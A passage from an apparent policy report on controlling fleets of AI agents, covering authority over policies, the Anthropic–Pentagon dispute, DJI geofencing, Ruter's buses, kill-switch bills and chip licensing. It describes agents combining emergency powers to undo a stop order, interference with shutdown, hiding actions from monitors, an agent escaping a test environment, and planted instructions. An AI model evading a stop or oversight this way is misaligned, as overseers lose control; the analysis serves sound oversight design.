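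Because of the phrase "under their control", the choice between central and local records also has legal consequences. If the only log is on a vendor's policy server, the company using the agents may have no legal duty to keep records and no log of its own to show an auditor. The company's contract with the vendor should therefore give it a copy of the log.

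## Who may set, override or refuse the policy

A good log can show an auditor who changed a rule, but not whether that person should have had the power to change it. Where the rule runs doesn't settle this either. Claude Code enforces a company's managed settings on the developer's own laptop, yet the developer can do little more than decline certain changes. Conversely, a company can rent a policy server from AWS and write all the rules on it.

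Six parties may claim some authority over a fleet. In the coding fleet, the model vendor trains the model, and a platform operator runs the cloud service that connects agents to it. The deploying organisation is the company that puts the agents to work, and the users are its developers. The other two are the state and affected third parties, such as the customers whose data is on the laptops, who never chose the agents but may suffer from their mistakes.

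Their authority consists of five powers, which different parties can hold:

| Power | What the holder can do | Typical holders in the coding fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Add a rule or make one stricter | The company's security staff; the vendor, through its terms of use and the model's training |
| Loosen | Remove a rule or grant an exception | Usually whoever wrote the rule |
| Stop | Halt one agent or all of them | A developer, for one agent; the company, for the fleet; the vendor, if it hosts the model |
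| Inspect | See the rules, decisions and records | The company; in part the vendor; an auditor, if a contract or law allows it |
| Appeal | Have someone else reconsider a decision | A developer, by asking the security staff; third parties, often only by going to court |

Someone can formally hold a power but be unable to use it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a paper on civilian control of military AI, sets four conditions for effective control. The holder must have an accurate picture of the system, be able to send an order that the system accepts as genuine, have that order carried out in time, and confirm the result with evidence that doesn't come only from the system.

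### The case for central authority

Central rules give everyone the same protection. Suppose 100 teams each write their own rules, and each has an independent 1% chance of accidentally allowing uploads of customer data. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If one equally careful team writes the rules for everybody, the chance is 1%, although a mistake would then affect all 100 teams. A single leak is enough to harm a customer whose data every team can read, so such a customer is much safer with one set of rules.

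A central authority can also correct a mistake once instead of 100 times, and the customer knows whom to hold responsible.

The best argument against letting owners loosen their agents' rules is that the owner gains while someone else may bear the harm. A drone pilot who flies near a wildfire gets pictures, while the crew of a firefighting aircraft risks a collision. Leaving the decision to owners works for the careful majority but fails with the reckless few the rules are meant to restrain.

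Supporters of local authority can reply that a central team can correct an error quickly only once it knows about it, and people working locally usually notice first. The responsible party may also be a foreign vendor that an injured person cannot practically sue. A central controller can be reckless too, and it then loosens the rules for every agent at once.

### The case for local authority

People close to the work know things that a distant rule-writer doesn't. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Unlike most users, a disease-control agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens.

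Local authority also helps with continuity and privacy. A hospital that controls its own agents can keep using them if the vendor goes bankrupt or has a dispute with it. The hospital also doesn't have to send descriptions of its patients to someone else's server for approval.

Protection from coercion is probably the most important advantage of letting only the owner of each device loosen its rules. An attacker then has to pressure thousands of owners. If the vendor can loosen the rules on every device, a government, a criminal or a new owner of the company can try to force it to do so.

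Supporters of central authority also have good replies. The person who asks for an exception is often the one who benefits from it. Local knowledge can reach a central authority through an appeal, as it did when Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to resolve the CDC's problem. Coercion also happens locally, and a manager can put pressure on one developer more easily than on a vendor with a legal department.

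A user should normally have the final say over a rule that protects only that user, but not over one that protects other people. The three disputes below are harder because the parties also disagreed about who could be trusted to decide.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two bans. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

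According to evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after supplying it to the Pentagon, or read the Pentagon's prompts. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested before use. This evidence contradicts the argument in a Pentagon memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The two bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

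The government did not rebut this evidence, and its argument changed. On 17 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers said that the threat was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and that real-time access was not the Department's true concern.

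Anthropic could not remotely stop or inspect the deployed government version of Claude, but it could write limits into the contract and into the training of the next version. The commercial version has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use. The government version had only a monitor that scored prompts for risk but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

Testing might miss a well-hidden flaw in a new version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge at a hearing in the separate appeals case called the technology "a fundamental black box". But the risk of hidden flaws is a reason for caution about every AI vendor, and the California court found nothing in Anthropic's technology that made it riskier than other vendors'.

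The government had a better argument about the power to loosen the bans. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of them. Even if the vendor has no switch, a commander who means to respect the contract would have to wait for an answer. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. The court answered that the Department could choose another vendor, which is a good answer at first but a weaker one once the customer depends on the product.

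The government was also trying to gain the power to loosen the restrictions itself. Before the designation, Hegseth warned that the Department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without them. Because the restrictions were in a contract with one company, the government could focus its pressure on that company.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a related order based on a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).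 Anthropic had told the same court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The majority reasoned that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, so its ruling is mainly about who may judge the risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

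A company that worries about its vendor's remote powers could copy the Pentagon's setup by running a fixed version of the model on its own systems. The vendor then can't switch the agents off in a dispute, but it also can't help if they misbehave, and the company still needs the vendor for new versions.

### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese drone maker DJI could restrict how its customers used their machines, a power Anthropic lacked over the Pentagon. In 2013, DJI introduced a geofencing system to keep its drones out of restricted places. The restrictions applied to customers' drones, but DJI decided which places they covered and when they ended.

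DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its US flight apps would use official maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The old no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app warns the pilot but no longer prevents the flight. The change covers airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

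DJI described this as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators". It argued that drone rules were sparse in 2013, whereas regulators now publish maps, enforce the law and can identify drones remotely. The argument has some merit, because a public authority answers to voters and courts and arguably has a better claim than a foreign manufacturer to decide where Americans may fly. DJI had made the same change in parts of Europe a year earlier. Washington was also threatening to ban its drones, but according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, it is unclear whether US restrictions on the company played a part.

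The FAA's rules did not change, and pilots still need its permission to enter these zones. But remote identification and fines work mostly after a flight, too late to prevent a collision. At about the time of the change, an unauthorised DJI drone collided with a firefighting aircraft (The Droning Company, *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones*, 2025). One collision can't show how well the old system worked. But the crews of such aircraft are at risk when a drone pilot ignores a warning, and they had no formal say in DJI's decision.

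Pilots had a limited power to refuse, because the new maps arrived only after a pilot connected the app to the internet and tapped "Update". A cautious pilot could presumably keep the old restrictions for a while, but that doesn't help much, because a reckless pilot has every reason to accept the update.

One remedy would be to require the FAA's agreement before a manufacturer removes such a lock. But DJI had added the lock voluntarily, and manufacturers may hesitate to add safety features they can't withdraw. A milder rule would require manufacturers to give notice a set period before removing a lock, so that regulators have time to object or to make the lock a legal requirement.

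### Ruter's buses

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, wanted to find out what power a manufacturer kept over a bus after selling it. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how it tested two buses inside a mountain, isolated from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

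The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air. Yutong could reach each of its buses directly for updates and diagnostics, and the battery and power controls were accessible over the mobile network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Nobody could drive it remotely, and its cameras were not connected to the internet. Ruter did not report that Yutong had misused its access.

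Yutong disputes the conclusion, calling remote control "technically impossible" and saying that updates need the operator's explicit approval and don't affect vehicle control systems (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*). Fortune (2025) reported that Movia, a Danish transport operator, cited later Norwegian findings that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Part of the disagreement may be over what "control" means, since someone who can't steer a bus may still be able to cut its power. But Ruter's finding about the power system conflicts with Yutong's account, and an independent test with published details would be the best way to settle the conflict.

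Movia also said that the problem affects all vehicles with this kind of electronics, wherever they come from. The same connection that could carry a harmful command is also used for repairs, so banning one country's buses would not solve the problem.

Ruter responded by taking some of the power for itself. All outside traffic to the bus's critical systems goes through one connection, which Ruter can cut off, for example by removing the SIM card, as Bus-News reported. Ruter is also introducing a delay so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus. The delay lets it refuse one update and still receive the others, but it has to employ people who can recognise a bad update, and urgent security fixes arrive later.

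Ruter expects this to become harder as buses gain more driver assistance and autonomy, because their systems will be more closely connected. An agent whose model runs in the vendor's cloud already depends on its connection and stops working if its owner cuts it. The time to ask for a separate, inspectable update channel is before buying, and Ruter is adding stricter security requirements to its future contracts.

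### Easy to stop, hard to loosen

In all three disputes, one party could make an important change alone, or another party feared that it could. The asymmetric rule for a company's administrators, which lets one of them stop the agents but requires two to loosen the rules, could also divide power between separate parties. Those parties should have different interests, because two managers who share a sales target are likely to approve the same bad exception, whereas a manager and a customer representative might not.

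Users should be able to refuse a change that gives the agent or its vendor new powers over them, such as access to their private messages, but not to remove basic limits that protect other people. Users who refuse should keep a working agent under the old rules. Claude Code doesn't offer this for new hooks, because it exits if the developer declines them. Vendors should deliver new powers and urgent security fixes in separate updates, because combining them can weaken the right to refuse.

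Whether a change loosens a policy can be hard to tell. A rule that sends every agent's record to the vendor for review may restrain the agents, but it gives the vendor a new power to inspect. A ban on outside e-mail seems stricter, but it could stop an agent from reporting a safety fault to a supplier. Whoever classifies a change as "stricter" therefore has some power, and others should be able to challenge the label.

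Appeals have to be quick enough to be useful. Anthropic waited six months for the California ruling. A developer whose agent can't install a needed library should get an answer from a person within an hour or so, and the limit should stay in force until then. Third parties also need a way to raise problems, such as an address where a customer can report a leak to someone with the power to stop the agent.

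Emergencies call for exceptions, but these should expire because an emergency rule can easily become the ordinary one. If a flaw forces the company to give its agents extra permissions for four hours, those permissions should then end unless someone other than the original requester renews them.

### When stopping does the harm

The asymmetric rule assumes that a needless stop does little damage. If p is the chance that the agents are about to cause serious harm, H is the size of that harm and S is the harm from stopping them, then stopping makes sense when

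p × H > S, or p > S / H

If a stop would cost the coding company $50,000 and a leak would cost $5 million, the company should stop the fleet when the chance of a leak is above 1%. Now suppose a hospital's agents order medicines and pass urgent test results to doctors. If stopping them abruptly would do half as much harm as the suspected fault, the hospital should stop them only when the fault is more likely than not.

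Letting many people stop the agents also makes false alarms more costly. Suppose six people have this power, a false alarm has a 5% chance of convincing each of them, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger in time. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Who must agree to a stop | Chance that a false alarm halts the fleet | Chance that a real danger goes unstopped |
|---|---|---|
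| Any one of the six | 26% | 0.4% |
| Any two of the six | 3.3% | 4.1% |

With 20 false alarms a year, the first rule produces about five needless stops, and the second produces less than one. The coding company would probably accept five, but a hospital might not.

An unrestricted power to stop agents can also be used for blackmail. A vendor that can halt a hospital's agents could threaten to do so in an argument over prices, and a hostile government could order the vendor to halt them. Ruter has more than 100 Yutong buses, so the manufacturer could do a lot of damage by stopping them all during the morning rush, even if it couldn't steer them. Customers often can't stop using a system immediately. Even the Pentagon, which called Claude an unacceptable risk, allowed 180 days to remove it.

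The hospital could require two people, one of them a clinician, to agree to a full stop, while letting any nurse stop an agent from acting on a particular patient. It also helps to stop only part of an agent's work, so that an agent that may have a fault in its medicine orders could lose the power to place them but still pass on test results. If staff regularly practise working without the agents, S falls, and the hospital can justify stopping them on weaker evidence. A contract could let the vendor stop the agents immediately only for a specific danger, and require months of notice for any other reason.

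### Vetoes, recovery and paralysis

An order to stop an agent also has to remain in effect. Sahoo and Shenk describe a military system in which civilian leaders have ordered a dangerous AI program to stop, while five agents with narrow jobs keep the rest of the system running. From the starting state, none of the five can undo the stop alone. But the scheduling agent can mark the program as critical and create a standby copy that the order doesn't cover. The continuity agent, whose job is to restart critical services, then starts the copy. Alternatively, the planning agent marks the program as critical, and the cyber-defence agent flags the official who gave the order as suspicious, which cancels the order. Of the 31 possible groups of agents, 10 can undo the stop.

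The agents get these abilities from four emergency powers. A different office approved each one. No single power is enough to undo the stop, but either of two pairs is. The four powers can be combined in 16 ways, including having none of them. Each dangerous pair appears in four combinations, and one combination contains both pairs, so 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the 16 are unsafe. An office that reviewed only its own power would find nothing wrong. Requiring several approvals therefore helps only if the approvers review the powers together.

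Sahoo and Shenk propose a stop that covers copies and agents cannot cancel, evidence from outside the system, and a separate way for officials to sign in if the agents lock them out. Officials should also be able to withdraw the continuity agent's power to restart programs. They must do this before or at the same time as the halt, or the agent could restart the program before losing that power. Emergency roles would expire, and only a different party could renew them. Important changes could need approval from institutions that represent different groups, whose vetoes would be narrow and temporary.

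The evidence for this is limited. Sahoo and Shenk worked out their results by hand for one invented system and ran no code or experiments. Their agents follow fixed rules and don't learn or plan, and the analysis shows what agents could do in such a system, not how often real agents would do it. It covers the stop and the recovery measures but not the institutional vetoes. They list "risk of paralysis" as the main drawback of the vetoes but don't measure it.

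A rough calculation suggests that giving every institution a veto could often block urgent changes. Suppose five institutions must all approve a change, and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting or not responding in time. The change then goes through only 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). If any three approvals are enough, it goes through 99% of the time, but two institutions with good objections can no longer block it. Full vetoes are probably best kept for a few changes that are hard to reverse, such as removing a basic limit.

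The stronger stop also has a drawback. In one of Sahoo and Shenk's examples, a legitimate service has to restart before a deadline while the register of stopped programs is unavailable. If the continuity agent fails open, it may also restart the forbidden program, and if it fails closed, the legitimate service will miss its deadline if the outage lasts long enough. The agent can avoid both outcomes only if it can tell the two programs apart without the register.

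These safeguards also strengthen whoever controls them. Sahoo and Shenk warn that a government that already dominates the courts and the legislature could use the safeguards to make its security agents more obedient and harder to check. They recommend that no single office control the stop mechanism, the outside evidence and the recovery route, and that tests include a case in which a senior official gives an unlawful order. They accept that these measures reduce the danger but cannot remove it where one group already controls all the offices.

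## What laws and vendor terms requiring remote control would change

A company can settle who may stop its agents and then find that a law or a vendor's contract requires something else. Proposals to make AI controllable from a distance often go by the name "kill switch", which covers at least five duties with different technical needs:

| Duty | Who carries out the stop | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
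| A person on the spot can stop the system | That person | A control on the machine, which needs no network |
| The operator can stop its whole fleet | The operator | A channel to every agent, or control of something they all need, such as the model |
| The operator must obey an official's order | The operator | The same, plus a way for the official to reach the operator |
| The state can stop the agents itself | An official | A government channel into the fleet |
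| The state can block a model's release | The developer | Nothing on the agents |

Direct access by the state is the only requirement that always calls for a new central channel into the fleet. An operator can stop its agents by refusing to renew their permits or by shutting off a model that it hosts. Blocking a release doesn't affect agents that already run on older models.

### California's two-minute rule

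California has required manufacturers of driverless cars to comply with new emergency provisions since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. An emergency official can send a manufacturer a "geofencing message" that marks out an area, such as the streets around a fire. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area, under the state's Vehicle Code as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

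The official's message goes to the company, which uses its own channel to the fleet, so the official never controls a car. The message must include an initial duration so that the restriction doesn't stay in place because someone forgot to lift it. The two sides set up the connection in advance. Once an official gives notice of wanting to use the system, the manufacturer has 30 business days to supply the necessary information.

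A company meets the two-minute deadline by sending the instruction, whether or not any car has moved. An earlier draft of the regulations seemed to require more, and some commenters objected that it went beyond the statute. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles agreed and changed the definition so that a manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet". During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, some stopped robotaxis blocked others. A company in that position could send the instruction within ten seconds and still have cars blocking a fire engine an hour later.

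The department's summary, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, also lists access to manual override systems and a two-way link on which companies must respond to first responders within 30 seconds. With manual override, a firefighter can move a car by hand even if the fleet's central channel fails.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. federal proposal closest to a fleet-wide stop is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

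The bill would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. If the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order a company to take any of these steps, provided the action was proportionate. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

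The bill covers only companies that operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product that includes such a system. The company must also offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would not cover the company with 10,000 coding agents, because its agents work only for its own staff. It might cover the company's model vendor, and an order to the vendor would then stop the company's agents too.

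The bill reaches running agents indirectly, through the model they depend on. Its definition of an AI system also includes software and hardware that use AI to operate autonomously, so a large vendor of hosted agents could be covered directly.

An incident counts if the system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also counts if the system interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission. These last three conditions require no minimum harm. The coding fleet proposes 28.8 million actions a day. If one in ten million were an unauthorised change to a safety restriction in pursuit of an unintended goal, the fleet would produce about three possible incidents a day. DHS would then nearly always have legal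 grounds for some order, and the main limit on its power would be that the order must be proportionate.

In another respect the bill is narrow, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. Two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties. A lawyer might argue that the test ended when the agent escaped its controlled environment, but the model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to applying the bill.

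The bill also does not specify how a company should verify that an order is genuine, how long an order lasts or when the system may restart. DHS would have to write detailed rules within 90 days of enactment, which could settle some of these questions. In drafting them, it would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

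### Bills that act mainly before release

Three other federal proposals focus on testing models and deciding whether companies may release them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Effect on running agents |
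|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with sponsors from both parties | Government testing before internal or external deployment | Possible, through emergency halting orders and developers' liability |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before release | Mostly indirect, by limiting which models agents can use |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary published in November | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Mostly indirect |

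The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating agents at work. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders, a power that would take effect almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start after 18 months. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a developer could owe damages for a coding agent's leak even after a customer had taken over day-to-day control of the agent.

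The original FRONTIER Act would have required large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A federal draft that circulated in June had a similar focus and left most organisations that deploy AI outside its direct scope, PYMNTS reported in *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Focusing on developers is reasonable for dangers that testers can find in a model. It does less about dangers that arise when an ordinary model is combined with careless permissions and a planted web page, a combination that may exist at only one customer.

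The federal government can already interrupt access to a model. Roll Call (2026) reported that in about June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current administration's approach to releases. A statute could make the power to interrupt access more predictable by requiring published criteria and a route of appeal.

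States may add their own requirements. After the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed, several state legislatures moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California lawmakers took up shutdown again on 7 December 2026, when they introduced a package that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so a vendor might have to meet several shutdown standards at once.

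### Chips that need permission to run

Hardware could enforce a limit itself while a remote party decided whether to extend its permission to run. For example, an AI chip might run only while it held a valid licence, a signed message with the chip's identity and an end date. The chip would check the signature and the date without contacting anyone, and the issuer could stop it by not sending the next licence.

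This is the expiring permit from the earlier discussion of stop commands, but with much longer periods. If a licence lasts 30 days and the chip renews it every week, the chip has at least 23 days left at the start of any outage, so it would keep running even if the issuer's server were down for three weeks. But a chip that had just renewed could also run for another 30 days after the issuer decided to stop it. That delay might be tolerable for a chip smuggled abroad, but it is too long for stopping an agent that is deleting files.

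The chip also needs a clock that its owner can't turn back. One alternative is to license hours of operation instead of calendar days, since a chip can count its own hours even when offline. A smuggler could then make the final licence last longer by running the chip less often.

Who signs the licences matters as much as how long they last. If every renewal needs the signatures of several countries, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Letting any three of five countries renew a licence would avoid that.

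The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal on tracking AI chips, would require a way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted exported chips. Supporters want to prevent smuggling to China. Verification could involve a site inspection, a company statement or a location signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

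A location signal can work by timing. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the reply came from no more than 1,000 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting the signing key, as researchers did with server processors in 2025, and answering from a machine closer to the server.

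A location check alone can't stop a chip from running, but if chips also needed licences, the issuer could renew only those whose replies came from an approved country. The check would then be part of a remote switch, so buyers abroad have some reason to worry about what a tracking requirement might lead to. A switch would also give attackers a new target. Anyone who stole the issuer's keys could license smuggled chips, and anyone who disabled its server for long enough could halt legitimate ones. The Stryker attack illustrates the risk of any command that every device accepts.

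In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly objected that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. This is one supporter's account, with nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

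A weak mechanism would be easier to build but also easier to evade. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which lists "periodic" inspections as one option. An owner who can predict an inspection can move chips back before the inspectors arrive, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits. Rehman also objects to the deadline, because exported chips could go without any mechanism for up to a year after enactment. Rehman has no legal background, but both points follow from the bill's text.

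In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that Congress was considering adding to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for decades. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding three chip-export bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act was probably one of them, but it was not yet law.

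### Conditions in a vendor's terms

Even without a law, a vendor can require remote control by making updates, telemetry (reports from the device) or the possibility of suspension a condition of use. For example, Claude Code checks for recent settings at startup, and it exits if a developer declines a new hook. Because the model normally runs on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic can also suspend a customer by refusing its requests.

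The startup check and the exit mostly serve the developer's employer, because its staff write the settings. The ability to suspend a customer gives the vendor power. A customer should therefore ask both whether a remote-control feature exists and who gives it instructions.

A company should also ask what happens if it refuses an update. A contract might say that updates are optional but that the agent stops working if it hasn't contacted the vendor for 30 days, which has the same effect as an expiring licence. If the vendor installs every update at once, the company also can't try each one on 100 laptops first. CrowdStrike's customers lacked that protection for detection rules.

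Even a simple permit reveals when a developer's agent was on, because the agent has to contact the vendor to renew it. An agent that renews every minute sends 480 messages in an eight-hour day. A company can reveal less by renewing permits through its own server, so the vendor learns only that the company's account is active.

New laws could make such conditions more common. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a covered vendor to be able to suspend any account that the vendor or DHS identified as likely to violate the law or the terms of service, which the vendor writes. The vendor would have to build this ability but would not have to use it for every breach. If the vendor and a customer disagreed about how the customer may use a model, the vendor could then find it easier to suspend the account than to negotiate.

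Liability could have a similar effect. If the SAFE AI Act made a developer liable for what its models did at a customer's site, the developer would have good reason to demand telemetry and compulsory updates. A fixed copy that the vendor cannot reach, like the one the Pentagon used, might become more expensive or unavailable.

### An order to halt 10,000 agents

Suppose the AI Kill Switch Act has become law. The coding company's 10,000 agents all use one vendor's hosted model, and agents on the same model have deleted backups at several other companies, causing more than $100 million in damage. At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday, DHS orders the vendor to stop the model.

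The vendor first has to verify that the order is genuine. A forged order would do as much damage as a real one, and an attacker could time it to coincide with another emergency. The safest method is to exchange keys beforehand, as California does with contact information, and to require two officials to sign the order. The vendor can also call back on a number it already has. A call might take five minutes, which is reasonable before shutting down a service used by thousands of companies but too long to meet a two-minute geofencing rule.

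The number of people who can safely hold such a power depends on what it covers. If 500 local officials could each send a message and each had an independent 1% chance per year of having their credentials stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%. California can probably accept this risk because a false message only keeps cars out of one area for a limited time. Very few people should have the power to halt every agent running on a model.

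The next problem is the order's scope, since the bill allows an order to cover the model everywhere, only the affected version, or only the accounts where something has gone wrong. Suspending a few accounts would leave the coding company's agents running, but they may go wrong too if the cause is an instruction planted in a popular code library.

A narrow order can also fail because agents switch models. Many gateways can send requests to a second vendor when the first one fails, so all 10,000 agents might resume work within seconds. This is a good outcome if the fault is in the first model, and the bill mentions backup systems. But if the planted instruction caused the problem, the second model may follow it too. The order has to specify whether it stops a model or a kind of activity. If it stops an activity, the company's own enforcement points have to block that activity, because the vendor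 can't control another company's model.

When the vendor cuts off the model, each agent finishes the command it is running and then stops. This is harmless for an agent that was reading a file. But if 3% of the agents are halfway through a change that needs several steps, such as moving a database, the cutoff will leave 300 jobs in an unsafe state. A better solution than allowing five more minutes, in which the fleet would propose another 300,000 actions, is to give each laptop a "stopping" policy that permits only a short list of actions, such as restoring the previous version of a file. Ordinary software on the laptop can carry out the simple actions after the cutoff.

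Suppose 200 agents are offline at 10 a.m. 150 of them have no other model, so they can't start new steps. The other 50 have a backup model on the device and a four-hour permit, and they could propose up to 72,000 actions before their permits ran out. The bill requires the vendor to confirm that it has carried out the order. The vendor could truthfully confirm that its hosted model has stopped while these 50 agents were still working. An accurate report would give separate numbers for agents that have stopped, agents that can't act without the vendor and agents with an unknown status.

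The vendor has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. DHS then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't, the request fails, so the vendor may wait a week for an answer. It can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The coding company can't use either route, because the bill gives these rights only to the covered company. The coding company is entitled to notice of the order "to the extent practicable". If the halt lasts a week, it loses five working days, or 400,000 agent-hours. Customers in this position should have a quick way to request a narrower order, especially if, like a hospital, they can show that stopping does harm.

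Restarting the agents needs a rule too. Under California's approach, the order would end after a stated period unless someone extended it. Automatic restart would be a mistake for a dangerous model, but the rule could still require DHS to renew the order every three days and give reasons each time. The vendor would also have to preserve the model and its records, which would help investigators find the cause. Once they had found it, the vendor could restart 100 agents, test them with the planted instruction, and then restart the rest in groups so that 10,000 laptops didn't all contact the server at once.

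### Setting a result or prescribing a channel

A law can specify a result, such as requiring 99.9% of a fleet to reach a safe state within ten minutes of a genuine order. Or it can prescribe a channel, such as requiring every agent to stay connected to a particular kind of stop server.

A rule that requires a result leaves the operator free to combine methods. The operator could push a stop command to online agents and give the rest permits that last less than ten minutes. A rule that requires a remote-control channel could be worse for both groups, because offline agents wouldn't receive the command and online agents would share a new point of failure. A company could install the channel, pass inspection and still have agents whose jobs continue elsewhere.

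But results are harder to check. If 3% of the fleet, or 300 agents, would fail to stop, an inspector who tests 100 agents at random still has about a 5% chance of seeing all of them obey. To support a claim that no more than 0.1% would fail, with the same confidence, the inspector needs about 3,000 successful stops. If each stop interrupts ten minutes of work, the test uses 500 agent-hours, which is acceptable for this fleet but not for a hospital in the middle of a shift. Tests also have to be unannounced, for the reason Rehman gives about chip inspections, and have to include offline agents.

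Requiring a standard channel helps when one official has to reach many companies. A fire chief, for example, shouldn't need a different procedure for each robotaxi firm. California's rule specifies the type of message and a time limit, but the limit applies only to sending an instruction. A stronger rule would also set a target for clearing the area, with an allowance for cars that are physically blocked, and require regular drills.

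The AI Kill Switch Act mostly specifies a result, the ability to stop a system, and leaves the method open. But its only time limit is "as soon as practicable", and it requires DHS to verify a stop after an emergency order without requiring a trial run first. The Chip Security Act also specifies a result, reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted. However, the Commerce Department would choose among the permitted mechanisms, so its rules could still require a particular channel.

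The best mandate would probably specify what a stop must achieve and prescribe only how the official connects to the operator, using a common format and strong authentication. The operator should be free to choose how to reach its agents, but should have to show in tests that its method works without causing too many false stops.

### Copied models and foreign fleets

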